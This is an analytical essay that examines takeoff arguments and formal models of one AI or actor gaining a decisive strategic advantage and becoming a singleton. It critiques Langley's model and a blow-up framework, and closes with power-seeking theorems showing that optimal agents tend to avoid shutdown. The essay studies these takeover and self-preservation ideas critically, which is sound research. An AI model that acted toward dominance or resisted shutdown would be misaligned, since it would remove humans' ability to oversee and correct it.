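# Can any real AI system reach the capability threshold that takeoff arguments assume?

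## What is the argument, and where does the threshold come in?

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, whether quickly or slowly. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that takeoff could leave one AI system, or the company or state that runs it, so far ahead that no rival could restrain it. They usually argue that if some system passes a certain level of capability, called the capability threshold, its lead grows until it dominates the rest. Proving this conditional would not prove the reachability premise, which is the claim that some real system can reach the threshold.

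### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument usually starts from a passage by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) quotes the passage and makes explicit that the process can repeat. One system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at everything else.

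The idea predates 1965. According to a timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control, and Good described the mechanism of the explosion in 1959. Good (1962) sketched a recipe in which people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

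Good's 1965 passage supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew, although James Barrat calls it a "simple and elegant proof" in a piece that Gizmodo published. A machine that outdoes every human designer can probably improve on human designs. But if it needed ten years to produce a successor that was 1% better, it would fit Good's definition without causing an intelligence explosion. The explosion requires a further premise about how fast the improvements come, and Good uses the word "unquestionably" in place of that premise.

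Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing part or all of the work of building more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. An intelligence explosion happens when recursive self-improvement speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Recursive self-improvement can therefore occur without an intelligence explosion. One of Ord's examples, AI systems helping to write the code for new AI systems, is already a minor case of recursive self-improvement.

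### Bostrom's singleton and the decisive advantage

In that passage, Good compared the machine with people and did not discuss other machines. The term for one agent above all others, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that enforces itself worldwide. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some sort.

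One route there is through technology. Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead, won by a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, could use its superiority to prevent other agencies from catching up. In chapter 5 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called this position a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead, in technology and in other respects, big enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that the notion is relative to the agent's situation, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough today. The level of capability required therefore rises as rivals improve.

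Chapter 4 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Katja Grace (2014) summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 6*, is about the speed of takeoff. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He describes the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. At first people supply most of the effort. At a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system becomes the main source, and each gain in its ability then adds to the effort behind the next gain. Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely, though a slow one remains possible.

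Grace reconstructed this reasoning in ten steps and said she did not think it held. The premise she found most controversial is that, before crossover, either a high ratio of effort to difficulty already produces explosive growth or crossover is close. Her example of ordinary feedback shows how far away crossover can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Nearly every useful technology feeds back into its own development to some small degree, but the loop matters only if the product supplies a large share of the inputs.

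### The argument in steps

Put together, Good's and Bostrom's ideas make an argument with five steps.

1. AI systems come to do the work of AI research.
2. Improvement then feeds on itself, so that each gain in capability brings the next one sooner.
3. One project gets to this stage before the others.
4. Its lead over them grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage.
5. It uses that advantage to prevent rivals from catching up, and becomes a singleton.

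Later writers often go through the argument's steps quickly. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, Aschenbrenner expected AI that could do any remote job by about 2027, which would greatly accelerate AI research. He expected vastly superhuman systems roughly a year later, and then a decisive military advantage. *The Free World Must Prevail*, the part of the series about competition with China, treats the last step as settled, saying that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". In this version of the argument, the dominant party is a state or an alliance that uses AI as its instrument.

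The five steps contain three thresholds, though writers on the subject commonly speak of only one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes an explosion that may start at a critical level of self-improvement capability. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, Alexey Turchin attributes a similar idea to Bostrom and to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and complains that people use "self-improving" as "magic words" that explain everything.

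The automation threshold is the level at which AI can do essentially all the work of AI research. The acceleration threshold is the point beyond which each improvement speeds up the next by more than rising difficulty slows it down. The dominance threshold is the level at which one actor would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could overcome all its rivals combined.

Distinguishing automation from acceleration helps answer an objection that Everitt and colleagues report from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked why the human level of intelligence should be special. It is special for automation because humans do the work that AI would have to take over. Acceleration depends instead on how fast research gets harder and how much each improvement helps, so it could begin well above the human level, below it, or not at all.

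A system could also pass the automation threshold without reaching the acceleration threshold. AI systems might do everything a laboratory's research staff used to do, but progress would still slow down if good ideas became harder to find and better systems did not compensate.

Even if a project's progress accelerates, it will not necessarily become dominant, partly because its rivals may be accelerating too. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading group's session on chapter 5, Grace pointed out that before crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Participants also argued over how large a lead a project would need. On one estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone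 else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the bar was too high, since a project might only have to overpower a small, well-chosen part of the economy. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. But on his figures, a 1,000-fold gain in productivity would not be enough by itself, even though it would be an explosion by any ordinary standard.

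Dominance without self-improvement is possible as well. Bostrom's example of a breakthrough in nanotechnology involves no AI that builds better AI.

### Four meanings of "reachable"

People who call a threshold reachable may mean any of four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

People who say that AI can reach the threshold may mean only that no law of nature rules out a system above it. They may mean that engineers could find a design for such a system and somebody could afford to build it. Good's lizard-to-Newton recipe was a claim of this kind. They may mean that the methods, chips, data and money now going into AI would be enough if the work continued, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast, which extrapolates trends in computing power, spending and algorithms. Or they may mean that one system could get there far enough ahead of its rivals for the gap to matter.

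The claim about rivals differs in kind from the other three because it concerns the order in which several parties reach the threshold. If every leading laboratory crossed the acceleration threshold in the same month, the threshold would be shown to be physically possible, buildable and on the present path, but nobody would have gained an advantage from it. The steps from a first project to a singleton depend on the claim about rivals, while most of the evidence offered for reachability concerns the other three.

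Good's forecast shows that these claims are independent. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. That 1965 claim about the path of development was wrong, but the error doesn't affect his argument that such a machine would lead to an explosion, because that argument never depended on the date.

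In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a published scenario of rapid AI progress, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that if "true superintelligence is possible", then it is a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons. This sentence moves from superintelligence being possible to its being an advantage, but it gives an advantage only if someone builds it and rivals lack it. Alexander adds this condition immediately afterwards, when discussing what follows "if you get it first". The nuclear comparison depends on the same condition. In Alexander's telling, the United States could have used its early lead to win outright, but it gave up the advantage by not doing so, and the Cold War followed. A reader who remembers only the first sentence will think that showing superintelligence is possible is enough to establish the advantage.

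### The growth equation

Many models of self-improvement start from a single equation:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

In the equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), A is capability, t is time, and dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises. The constant c sets the initial pace, and the growth exponent ε (epsilon) expresses how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, cA^ε. As capability rises, this rate rises if ε is positive, stays constant if ε is zero, which is exponential growth, and falls if ε is negative.

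Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty leads to the same equation. Suppose that after crossover, effort is proportional to the system's own capability, A. If the difficulty of further improvement grows as the square root of A, the ratio is proportional to A^0.5, and ε is −0.5. If difficulty stays constant, ε is 0. For ε to be positive, either improvement must get easier as the system gets better, or effort must grow faster than capability.

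The table starts each case at A = 1, with c equal to 1 per year.

| ε | A after 1 year | A after 2 years | A after 3 years | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 | 1.41 times the previous one |
| 0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | same as the previous one |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 21 | about 2,150 | 0.81 times the previous one |

After one year the three cases are close together, and noisy data might not be enough to distinguish them. By the third year they differ widely. The exponent ε also determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same curve as the leader, always three months behind. With ε at −0.5, the leader is 19% more capable after one year and 11% more capable after three. With ε at 0, the margin stays at 28%. With ε at 0.3, it grows from 40% after one year to a factor of about six and a half after three. The equation can't be used to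 determine whether a lead of that size would let anyone dominate the world.

With ε at 0.3, the solution goes to infinity after three years and four months. This is called singular growth, because it would reach infinity at a finite date if the equation held forever. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Some limit will stop the growth first, but the modellers claim that the curve could fit well over a large range of capabilities before then. Ord also argues that singular growth requires the generation time, which is the length of one self-improvement cycle, to shrink towards zero.

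The size of ε, and even its sign, depends on what A measures. Everitt and colleagues, again following Walsh, note that growth can look exponential on one measure and linear on another, such as a logarithmic scale. In several recent models, A stands for computational efficiency, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. Ord remarks that these models describe an explosion of AI labour more than one of intelligence.

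Authors write the exponent differently. Ord calls the whole exponent r, so r = 1 + ε. Langley, writing as ninjahawk in *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, uses 1 − β, so β = −ε and growth accelerates when β is negative.

If ε is constant, the equation has no threshold, because growth either outpaces an exponential from the start or never does. A threshold appears only if ε changes sign as capability rises. Langley, whose theorem concerns the emergence of a single dominant agent, builds the model this way, with β changing from positive to negative at a capability level T. The existence of this level is an assumption built into the model before any simulation runs.

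## How do formal models get from a threshold to a single dominant agent?

In May 2026 Nathan Langley self-published *The Singleton Attractor*, which puts most of this argument into equations and is the most explicit model of its kind. Langley models agents competing for resources, where an agent is any entity with a level of capability. Under five assumptions, Langley proves that the more capable of two agents has a lead that grows without limit.

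### The five assumptions

Langley writes S for capability, which is A in the growth equation above. The exponent ε means the same as before, so growth is faster than exponential when ε is positive.

1. **Growth law.** Each agent's capability grows at a rate equal to its resources multiplied by S^(1+ε).
2. **Resource share.** Each agent's share of the resources is proportional to S^α. If α is 0, all agents get equal shares. If α is 1, an agent that is twice as capable gets twice as much, and if α is 2 it gets four times as much.
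3. **Fixed total.** The total amount of resources, R, never changes, so one agent's gain is another's loss.
4. **Reachable threshold.** At some capability level T, which an agent can reach, ε changes from negative to positive. Langley labels this assumption A4.
5. **Unequal starts.** One agent begins ahead.

For agent i, the first three assumptions combine into a single equation:

dS_i/dt = R × [S_i^α / (S_1^α + S_2^α + …)] × S_i^(1+ε)

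The term in square brackets is the agent's share. Capability therefore helps an agent both by bringing it more resources and by changing how well it uses them.

Langley took the parts from older work. In the blog post on the project, ninjahawk traces the resource rule to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources. But Omohundro's argument does not imply that shares follow a power of capability, and it gives no value for α. The competition between agents comes from the Lotka–Volterra equations of ecology, in which a 1% advantage in growth rate eventually makes one species thousands of times more numerous than another that lives on the same food.

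### Is the growth law Yudkowsky's?

Langley credits the growth law to Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its gains in improving itself. Its first seventy pages, which include the main discussion of growth curves, contain no equation of the form dS/dt = S^(1+ε).

The nearest equation there is y′ = e^y, where y is the logarithm of computer speed. Yudkowsky derived it by assuming that computer speeds double every 18 months of researchers' working time, and that the researchers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and speed goes to infinity after 36 months. If S is speed itself, so that S = e^y, the equation becomes S′ = S², which is Langley's growth law with ε equal to 1. Yudkowsky offered it as a deliberately naive extrapolation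 and added that "we might not believe this as a quantitative estimate". The credit is too generous, since this is one special case in which ε never changes sign.

A closer precedent for the threshold, in the same work, is Yudkowsky's prediction that a self-improving mind would either get stuck without outside help or break through into a fast explosion, with only a narrow band of cases in between. Langley's T is a mathematical version of that border. Yudkowsky's mind stalls below the border, but in Langley's equation the leader's capability keeps rising without limit. The leader will therefore reach any finite T given enough time, although a follower may level off below it. The main claim in A4 is that such a threshold exists.

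Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which k is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k stays slightly above 1, it grows exponentially. The first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. A constant k above 1 corresponds to ε = 0 in the growth law. A self-improvement process could therefore sustain itself without reaching Langley's T, where growth becomes faster than exponential.

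### The derivation for two agents

Langley's result for two agents has a short derivation when both have the same constant ε. Call the leader's capability S1 and the follower's S2. Dividing the leader's growth equation by the follower's cancels the total resources and the sum in the denominator, which leaves

dS1/dS2 = (S1/S2)^(1+γ), where γ = α + ε.

Collecting the S1 terms on one side and the S2 terms on the other, and then integrating, gives

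S2^(−γ) − S1^(−γ) = constant.

If γ is positive, the constant is also positive, because the leader starts ahead. As S1 grows without limit, S1^(−γ) shrinks to zero, so S2^(−γ) approaches the constant. The follower's capability therefore levels off at a finite value while the leader's keeps rising.

In the paper's default case, α is 1, ε is −0.5, and the agents start at 1.1 and 1.0, so γ is 0.5 and the constant is 1 − 1/√1.1, or 0.0465. The follower's ceiling is 1/0.0465², which is about 460. When the leader reaches the threshold T of 3, S2^(−0.5) equals 1/√3 + 0.0465, or 0.624. The follower is then at about 2.57, and the lead has grown from 10% to 17%.

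The ceiling depends heavily on the head start. If the leader had begun at 1.01 instead of 1.1, the follower would have levelled off at about 40,600. The result also requires γ to be positive, which means α must be above 0.5 when ε is −0.5. If α were 0.3, the ratio between the agents would shrink towards 1, because the follower's faster proportional growth would outweigh the leader's larger share of resources. Langley's claim that the leader's ratio grows before anyone has crossed the threshold therefore depends on γ being positive.

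### What the threshold adds

In the default case, then, the leader wins even if ε stays negative and no agent's growth ever accelerates, because a fixed pool of resources is divided in proportion to capability. The threshold affects how long the leader takes to win.

The table compares the default case, which has no threshold, with a version in which ε jumps from −0.5 to 0.3 as soon as an agent reaches T. The value 0.3 comes from one of ninjahawk's runs. The sudden jump simplifies the simulations, which use a smooth switch. Times are in the model's own units, with total resources set to 1.

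| | No threshold | ε jumps to 0.3 at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reaches 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Follower reaches 3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Leader is ten times as capable as follower | 118 | 4.5 |
| Leader's capability goes to infinity | never | 5.6 |
| Follower's ceiling | about 460 | about 5.1 |

With the threshold in place, the leader gets ten times ahead in 4.5 time units instead of 118, and then goes to infinity at a finite time. Langley calls this finite-time separation. Being the only agent above the threshold T has little effect on the outcome, because the follower crosses it only 0.6 time units after the leader and its growth law then has the same positive ε. The follower still loses because the leader has reached 5.15 by then and takes a growing share of a fixed total.

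Langley's third result is that equality between agents is unstable. Two agents with exactly equal capability get equal shares and grow at equal rates, so they stay equal. But if one is slightly ahead and γ is positive, its proportional growth rate is slightly higher, and the gap widens.

Capability becomes infinite only because the equation treats improvement as continuous. Ord's objection applies here, since this kind of growth requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. The infinity also inflates some of the figures in the blog post. ninjahawk compares two runs at time 6.8 and reports a ratio between the agents of 1.55 without the threshold and 19,336,447 with it, calling this a "phase change". The ratio depends mainly on how close to the infinity it is measured. In the table's example, the leader is ten times as capable as the follower about one time unit before that point,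 and a million times as capable 0.03 units before it.

### More than two agents

Langley proves these results for two agents and conjectures that they extend to larger numbers. The extension is not hard to prove when all agents follow the same growth law. Adding agents adds terms to the sum in the denominator, but at any moment the sum is the same for every agent, so it still cancels when one agent's equation is divided by another's. Every agent except the leader then levels off. The argument also works when ε depends on capability, provided the dependence is the same for every agent.

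The case is harder when agents have different growth laws. A follower whose ε turned positive at a lower level of capability could overtake the leader, so the initial ranking would no longer determine which agent wins.

ninjahawk simulated ten agents in 200 trials, and the initial leader won all 200. If the agents share one growth law and there is no noise, no other result is possible. To change places, two agents would first have to become equal, and equal agents stay equal. The 200 trials check that the code solves the equations correctly, but they add no evidence about who would win a real contest.

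According to a formula that ninjahawk fitted to the simulations, the time until one agent is ten times as capable as the rest grows almost in proportion to the number of agents. This is because the agents share a fixed total of resources, so each of ten similar agents starts with a tenth. Doubling the initial gap shortens the time by only about 10%. The time unit has no fixed length, and ninjahawk at one point sets it to ten million years to apply the model to civilisations in space. The paper also fits the growth law to AI data, but the theorem doesn't depend on those fits.

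### Noise and late entrants

To model good and bad luck, ninjahawk added random noise in proportion to each agent's capability and ran 300 trials at each of several noise levels. The leader, which began 10% ahead, won every trial with almost no noise, 74% with moderate noise, and 47% at the highest level, which is no better than chance. One agent became dominant in every trial, and ninjahawk concludes that a singleton "always forms".

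Langley's paper withdraws that conclusion and puts the probability that a singleton forms under noise strictly between 0 and 1. Over any fixed period, bad luck will sometimes keep both agents below the threshold. The simulations could not have shown certainty, since 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. The correction matters to anyone citing the project because the blog post calls a single dominant agent "the inevitable long-run attractor".

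A newcomer could also displace the leader. ninjahawk measured how capable a late entrant would have to be, as a multiple of the original capability, to displace an agent that had crossed the threshold. A factor of 3 was enough at the moment of crossing, but the entrant needed a factor of 19 about one time unit later, 2,356 after two units, and more than a million after three. The requirement grows this fast because the leader's capability approaches infinity in the model, so the barrier would be much lower if growth hit a limit.

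In another experiment, new agents kept arriving at random, some of them very capable. The incumbent survived in 99% of trials with one arrival per hundred time units, 88% with one per four units, and 48% with one per unit. With about six per unit, it never survived. ninjahawk attributes the losses to the period before any agent crosses the threshold, when there are too many agents for any one of them to gather enough resources. However, a newcomer may still become dominant after the incumbent falls.

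In all these runs, a newcomer or follower has to make its own progress, because the growth law has no term for learning from others. Yudkowsky treated learning from others as a central question. China has grown faster than Australia because it can cheaply import existing knowledge, even though one might expect compounding knowledge to keep widening the most advanced country's lead. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky's explanation is that improvements in human genes did not spread to chimpanzees.

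Yudkowsky listed conditions under which one AI project would pull ahead in the same way: few projects are in the lead, they keep their research secret, their systems are too different to exchange improvements, and the first to take off does so because of an idea it hasn't shared. Langley's equations assume this kind of complete separation from the start. Adding a term that let followers copy part of the leader's progress would work against the widening gap, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

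### Coalitions

Several weaker agents might join forces to stop the strongest one. ninjahawk found that two agents with a combined capability of 2.0 could keep a rival at 1.1 from ever reaching the threshold by pooling their strength. When eight agents, each at 1.0, formed a coalition against the same rival, they won 88% of the resources but divided them equally. Each member got 11%, while the rival got 12% and reached the threshold first. No member had deserted, since each did better inside the coalition than outside it.

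The resource rule gives those shares when α is 1. In the paper, whether a coalition fails depends on α, which is how strongly capability translates into resources, and the critical value is about 0.64. Nobody has measured α for AI developers.

The result also assumes that the coalition's members cannot pool their resources in one member. If the eight agents gave all 88% to a single member, that member would at first grow about seven times as fast as the rival and would cross the threshold well before it. ninjahawk says that only a full merger would work, and that the merged body would be a new leader to which the theorem applies. But allies can fund a joint project without merging, as states do with weapons programmes and companies do with joint ventures. One agent would still become dominant, but it could be one that the coalition had chosen and might have some control over.

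ninjahawk also compared three arrangements in 50 trials each. In one, the agents did not cooperate. In another, everyone except the current leader always combined against it, and in the third, agents cooperated only while it paid them individually. A dominant agent emerged in every trial, and the average time until it had a tenfold lead was 10.09 in all three. The post explains that cooperation brings down the first leader, after which the strongest of its opponents takes its place. It is odd, though, that replacing the leader should leave the average unchanged to two decimal places. The same figures would appear if the cooperation rule had barely affected the runs, so they are weak evidence that cooperation cannot delay dominance.

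### Separate resources

Competitors might also avoid a contest by living on different resources, as species in different niches do. According to ninjahawk, Bostrom's 2005 paper on singletons allows for stable coexistence on these grounds, but the simulations seem to contradict this. At time 15, one agent was on average 265,477 times as capable as the other when their resources were identical, and still 1,103 times as capable when their resources were entirely separate. ninjahawk explains that the agent with the head start crosses the threshold first in either case, so its growth accelerates before the other's does.

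With the default starting values, this may mean little. Suppose each agent has its own fixed supply of resources, equal to the other's. The leader's advantage then shrinks from 10% to 6% by the time the leader reaches the threshold, because nothing offsets the follower's faster proportional growth. The follower crosses the threshold a tenth of a time unit later and from then on repeats the leader's path with the same delay. When the leader's capability goes to infinity, the follower's is about 130,000. The ratio becomes enormous, but only during the very short interval before the follower's capability also goes to infinity. The model has no equation for conflict, so it can't be used to determine whether the leader could stop the follower during that interval.

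ninjahawk concludes that agents can coexist stably only if one of them can never reach the range where growth accelerates. That can't be right as worded, because the other agent could still reach it and would then leave the first behind. On the model's own equations, a lasting balance would need every agent to stay below the threshold.

### When a single system runs away

A different line of work drops the competition and looks at one system alone. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, asked under what conditions capability could become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. They write I for capability and p for the exponent that corresponds to 1 + ε. If capability grows at least as fast as aI^p, where a is a positive constant and p is above 1, it blows up no later than

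I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p−1)).

With a starting capability of 1, a equal to 1 and p equal to 1.3, capability becomes infinite after three and a third years, which matches the case of ε = 0.3 in the growth equation above. If growth is no faster than aI^p with p at or below 1, and a stays bounded, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, though it may still grow very large.

Jafari and colleagues split the exponent into parts. One part is the effect of capability on its own improvement through better algorithms. The others are the effects of computing power, data and energy, each of which counts only to the extent that it grows with capability. A system whose algorithmic feedback was too weak to cause blow-up could therefore pass the limit if its success also brought in more chips and power. Langley's model excludes this possibility because it fixes the total amount of resources, so agents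 can gain them only from one another.

The framework also includes physical limits. Computing takes electrical power, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and data can move in and out of memory only so fast. Jafari and colleagues turn these limits into a ceiling on how much useful processing a facility can do per second. The ceiling prevents blow-up only if the progress a system gets from a given amount of processing rises no faster than in proportion to its capability. Langley's agents show why this condition is needed. Their resources are capped from the beginning, but the leader's capability still goes to infinity because it uses its resources better and better.

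The main blow-up theorem has a gap at the threshold. Jafari and colleagues assume fast growth only above some level I₁, but state that capability blows up even if the system starts below that level. The theorem is sound for a system that starts at or above I₁. For one that starts below, it also needs the premise that the system reaches I₁, which the stated assumptions don't guarantee. Their formula for this case also gives a negative upper limit on the blow-up time, −0.5, when p = 2, a = 1, the system starts at 1 and I₁ is 2.

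The capability measure that Jafari and colleagues propose also doesn't fit their main theorem. They want operators to test for runaway growth with real data, and they define capability by how close a system's error on a set of benchmarks is to the lowest possible error. Capability on this scale has a maximum because error can't fall below that limit. It could reach the maximum suddenly, which their definition of a singularity allows, but it could never go to infinity as the theorem describes.

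Jafari and colleagues leave interactions between several agents to future work. Their conditions therefore concern the acceleration threshold alone.

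## What does a conditional result of this kind establish?

Langley proved that if five assumptions hold, the leader's advantage grows without limit. The results of Jafari and colleagues on blow-up are also conditional. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if its premises are also true. A proof shows only validity. Langley's proof therefore gives no reason to raise the probability of A4, the assumption that an agent can reach a level of capability where growth becomes faster than exponential.

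Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that all five assumptions hold must, by the theorem, put the probability of a runaway leader at 10% or higher. The theorem sets no upper limit, because a leader might also run away under other assumptions. A reader who is instead sure that no developer could outgrow the rest must conclude that at least one of the five assumptions is false.

Langley, a physics student who works independently, writes in the paper that its structure is "close to tautological". This is fair but a weak criticism, since the premises of any theorem already contain its conclusion. The problem is repeating the conclusion without the premises, as Langley does on a personal website by describing a single dominant intelligence as "the inevitable long-run outcome in any competitive recursive-improvement environment". The word "any" includes environments without a threshold, without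 a resource rule like Langley's, or with followers who copy the leader.

A conditional theorem can be useful before anyone knows whether its assumptions are true. Langley had to state formally assumptions that Good and Bostrom left in prose, so a reader can now remove them one at a time and check whether the conclusion still follows. The assumptions it depends on are worth measuring, and nobody needs to argue about the rest.

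### Which premises do the work

In Langley's default case, the rule for sharing resources is enough to make the leader win, even without a threshold. The result doesn't depend on the total amount of resources, R, being fixed, because R cancels out of the derivation and would do so even if it changed over time. Doubling R would bring both agents to the same outcome in half the time, with the follower still levelling off at about 460. The quantity to measure is α, which expresses how strongly capability attracts resources. If one developer has systems twice as capable as another's and 1.4 times the computing power, α is about 0.5. When ε is −0.5, this is the break-even value, at which the ratio between the two developers' capabilities neither grows nor shrinks.

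Langley's paper calls the separation without a threshold exponential, but the equations give a slower kind of growth. Once the follower has levelled off, the leader holds nearly all the resources and improves at a rate close to S^0.5. Its capability then rises roughly as the square of time, which is a power law. The separation would be exponential if ε were exactly zero, or if total resources grew exponentially, but Langley's default case has neither. With R set to 1, the time elapsed is 2(√S1 − √1.1) + 2(√S2 − 1), which gives these dates:

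| Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's | Time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 118 |
| 100 | 421 |
| 1,000 | 1,354 |
| 10,000 | 4,293 |

Under exponential separation, each tenfold increase would take the same time. Here each takes about three times as long as the one before.

The word "reachable" in A4 adds nothing to the model, because growth below the threshold never stops. Even if T is a million, the leader reaches it after about 2,040 time units. Langley chose a growth law without a ceiling, and that choice guarantees that an agent in the model can get that far.

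A ceiling on capability would change the result. Suppose improvement slows to a halt at a capability of 2.9, just below a threshold of 3. The leader and the follower both approach 2.9, so the ratio between their capabilities shrinks towards 1. No runaway occurs, even though the resource rule and the head start are the same as before. People who doubt that real systems can reach the threshold usually have a physical or economic ceiling like this in mind, and the theorem is not evidence against their view.

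Langley's theorem on finite-time separation also requires the follower to stay below T while the leader is above it. In the default case with ε jumping to 0.3, this condition fails long before the leader's capability goes to infinity, because the follower crosses T soon after the leader. The leader still pulls away, but again because of the resource rule.

### A large ratio and a short delay

Giving each agent its own resources shows what the threshold does without the resource rule. If ε is 0.3 for both agents and each has one unit of resources, an agent that starts at S reaches infinity after S^(−0.3)/0.3 time units. Starting from the moment when the leader is at 3.0 and the follower at 2.57, the leader takes 2.40 time units and the follower takes 2.51.

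At 2.40 the ratio between them is infinite. Yet the follower is on the same curve and gets to the same point 0.11 time units later. If a time unit is a year, the follower is six weeks behind. (If it kept the slower growth law until it crossed the threshold itself, the delay would be 0.26 units, or about three months.)

No real system becomes infinitely capable, so the table covers the case where growth stops at some high ceiling. It gives the leader's largest lead, which occurs when the leader reaches the ceiling, and the time the follower then needs to get there.

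| Capability at which growth stops | Leader's largest lead | Follower arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 times | 0.11 |
| 1 million | 46 times | 0.11 |
| 1 billion | about 15,600 times | 0.11 |

The largest lead depends almost entirely on where growth stops, which the model can't determine. The delay is six weeks in every row, and after it the two agents are equal again, so even a ratio of 15,600 doesn't by itself settle the contest.

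The delay would be much longer if the agents competed for the same resources. With a shared total of 1 and a ceiling of 1,000, the follower is at about 5 when the leader stops improving, and it needs another 95 time units to catch up. The calculation assumes the leader keeps taking more than 99% of the resources after it can no longer use them to improve. So even with a threshold, a lasting lead depends on the leader's control of resources.

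### From a growing lead to a singleton

Langley represents capability as a single number, so one agent can be described as ten times as capable as another. But real rivals have different strengths and weaknesses. One might be better at designing chips but worse at defending its own computers, and a weaker rival with nuclear weapons could still deter a stronger one. An agent's average ability could grow a thousandfold and still leave it with a weakness that a rival could exploit.

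Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines an agent as having a decisive strategic advantage if it has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Takahashi argues that a slight lead in predicting opponents would not be enough, because the computation needed usually grows much faster than the size of the problem. If looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much computation, a leader with a million times its rival's computing power can look only six moves further ahead.

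A short lead could still matter if the leader used it well. Takahashi describes a "frozen accident," in which an agent gains a nearly decisive advantage by luck and makes it permanent before the others catch up. The outcome would then depend mainly on whether the delay is longer than the time needed to disable a rival, and Langley's model covers only the delay.

A diverging ratio is also not a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because a leader that ignored everyone else would not create a world order, however capable it became. Concluding from the leader's capability that it would rule requires a premise about what it would try to do, and Langley's agents have no goals except, implicitly, growth.

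### The theorems on power-seeking

Researchers have tried to supply that premise mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents that move among a finite number of states, receive a reward in each, and always follow the best possible plan. They defined a state's power as the reward an agent could collect from there onward, averaged over many possible sets of goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down stays in one state and can expect an average of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states picks the better one and can expect 2/3.

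The main results concern what is best under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues considered every way of shuffling a reward function's values among the states. They proved that, under certain conditions, if one action leaves an agent with all the options that another does, once the states are relabelled, then the first action is better than the second in at least as many shufflings as it is worse. Suppose an agent can end up shut down or in either of two other states, and the three rewards are all different. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six shufflings, so avoiding it is better in the other four. With 99 other states, avoiding shutdown is better in 99% of shufflings.

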